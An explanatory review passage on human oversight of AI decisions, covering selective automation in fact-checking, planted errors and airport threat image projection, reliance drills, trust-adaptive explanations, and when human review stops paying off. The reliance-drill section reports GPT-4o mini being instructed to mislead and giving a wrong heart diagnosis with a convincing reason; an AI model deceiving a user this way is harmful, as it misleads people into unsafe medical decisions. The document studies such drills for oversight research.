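In selective automation, the system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person, usually without showing its own answer. When the answer is hidden, the person can't rely on it too much or too little.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out when this should help and then tested it. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true actually were.

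Write x for the AI's estimate, and V(x) for the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see that estimate. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The system should therefore decide the case itself when:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

A first experiment with 1,501 people measured V(x). These are its estimates at three levels of x.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person decides after seeing the estimate |
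|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident. The researchers calculated that the AI should decide whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They tested this policy and several others on 2,000 new people.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |
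| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of estimate | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |

In selective automation, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to people. This was significantly more accurate than either the AI alone or people who saw all its estimates, though only by a few points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Selective automation had a larger effect on workload. Without estimates on the uncertain cases, people spent an average of 16 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, compared with about 45 seconds when they saw an estimate for every statement.

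Agarwal and colleagues also investigated why people made too little use of the AI's confident estimates. The main cause was people's overconfidence in their own judgement. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. People also spent less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm.

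More information about the AI's accuracy would therefore have helped these participants little, because they needed to know how often they themselves were wrong. Not knowing this may also help explain why people in the dot experiments underused an aid whose reliability they knew. Professionals may need a different remedy, since an earlier study involving two of the same researchers found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident.

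Selective automation leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. About 19% of the statements that GPT-4o rated as likely to be true were false, and the system would have passed all of them. That error rate may be acceptable for trivia, but not for cancer screening. The method also depends on calibration, which can fail when the cases change.

Cohen and colleagues calculated that a similar policy would have raised accuracy on their puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied the policy to answers people had already given, so the result is a benchmark and doesn't show how people would behave under it.

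### Planting errors to keep people alert

Managers rarely know how many errors their staff miss, because the missed ones stay hidden. Adding known errors to the assistant's output lets managers count how many of those the staff miss. It also makes errors more common, which might keep people looking for them.

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners otherwise get almost no feedback, because real threats are so rare. Airports can also use the projected images to measure each screener's hit rate. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

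Screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore learn to spot fakes instead of threats. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. They would then have missed about 18% of the realistic images, compared with 12% of all images.

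Estimating one person's hit rate reliably also takes many seeded errors. With only ten, someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer, and someone who catches 60% has a 17% chance of catching at least eight. A manager using such a test could retrain the better checker by mistake.

Tests should include correct outputs as well as planted errors, so that people can't score well just by objecting to everything. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An organisation can use both figures to estimate the total harm at the system's real error rate.

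*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations run reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly makes the AI's advice worse and observes whether the user follows it on a problem the user would have solved better alone. The investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one example, GPT-4o mini was instructed to mislead, and it named the wrong heart condition and gave a convincing reason for it.

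Hunter and colleagues propose a drill in which an investigator deliberately introduces a mistake to test the user, much as companies send fake scam emails to test their employees. The investigator first chooses the mistake and assesses the risk. After the drill, they repair any damage, explain the exercise to the user and offer help if needed, starting with a simple warning and moving on to a training course. Hunter and colleagues did not test whether the drill works.

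Seeded errors are riskier in medicine than in airport screening. If a screener misses a projected gun, the bag is still harmless, but a doctor who misses a seeded error in an email may send a patient false medical advice. A hospital that plants errors therefore needs a reliable way to stop every one its doctors miss before it reaches anyone. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for live drills, and recommend a separate training environment there. But people may behave more carefully in training, which would make the results less realistic.

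Drills can also damage working relationships. Employees may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment, or may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They may also overcorrect and reject good advice. In one experiment, fake targets almost tripled false alarms in a simulated screening task, which suggests that this is a real danger. A few drills a year could still measure how well people check but, judging by *Looks Fine to Me*, they would probably do little to keep people alert between drills.

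### Adjusting to the person

The same message can help someone who trusts an assistant too much and harm someone who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore adapted the support to each person's current trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

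Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both over-reliance and under-reliance. When doctors and the AI disagreed, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

When trust fell below 5, the system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers tried this first with a simulated AI and then with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The table shows the results with the real model for problems where the person initially disagreed with it.

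| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Total inappropriate reliance, the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, also fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the adjustment did not simply replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Timing seems to matter, because showing supporting explanations on every problem made doctors less accurate in the experiments with the simulated AI. A forced ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

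The supporting explanations may have helped partly by slowing people down, since participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The groups were also small, with 20 or 30 people each. And the comparison covers only moments of low or high trust, which the support itself could have made more or less common.

The method would be hard to use at work because people would have to report their trust after every item, and in most jobs they don't learn the right answer straight away. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, but even their best estimates correlated with the reported ratings at only about 0.5. High trust is also sometimes appropriate. If the assistant is much more accurate than the user, giving the user reasons to doubt it could turn appropriate reliance into disuse. A better system would respond to the gap between the person's trust and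 the assistant's accuracy on the kind of item being checked.

### When human review should give way to another safeguard

As an assistant improves, it makes fewer errors, and those that remain are often harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found this in face recognition, where software sometimes wrongly matches photographs of two different people.

Even untrained reviewers removed a significant number of these false matches. But *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) also reports that stricter security settings, which reduced the number of false matches, made reviewers less able to catch the remaining ones. Review still helped under the stricter settings, but less.

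Human review may already add almost nothing to fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements, and people who saw its estimates and made every decision would be right on 83.0%. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people and be right on 86.7% overall. For 10,000 statements, people would review about 1,390 and prevent about 30 or 40 errors, or roughly one for every 40 reviews. By the checking rule, this is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies more than about 40 reviews.

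These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key and attributed 12 of the disagreements to wrong or ambiguous labels.

When reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct, an organisation should spend the effort on something else, such as testing the output with software, requiring a second source for important facts, or making actions reversible. For example, if an agent can only move files to a recoverable folder, a person does not need to approve each deletion.

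One objection is that people provide accountability as well as accuracy. A court could fine Aarons, but not ChatGPT, for his false brief. But naming someone as responsible doesn't enable them to catch errors. Vicente and Matute, citing work by Green and Laux, warn that unfounded faith in human oversight can make the developers, companies and government agencies behind a system less accountable. They also suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgement because they fear being blamed if they contradict it and are wrong. An organisation can hold someone responsible for the choice of system, its limits and its measured error rate without asking them to approve every output.

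People may also notice unusual failures that no test anticipated, such as an update that makes a system approve everything. An average over ordinary cases doesn't measure this benefit. The studies of first failures suggest that people often miss such surprises, but they can notice a widespread failure without checking every item. Suppose staff check a random 200 of each week's 10,000 outputs and catch half of the errors in that sample. They would find about one error a week at an error rate of 1%, and about ten if the rate jumped to 10%. But a sample that small would probably miss a single disastrous output, so if one output could do serious harm, the system also needs firm limits on what it can do.
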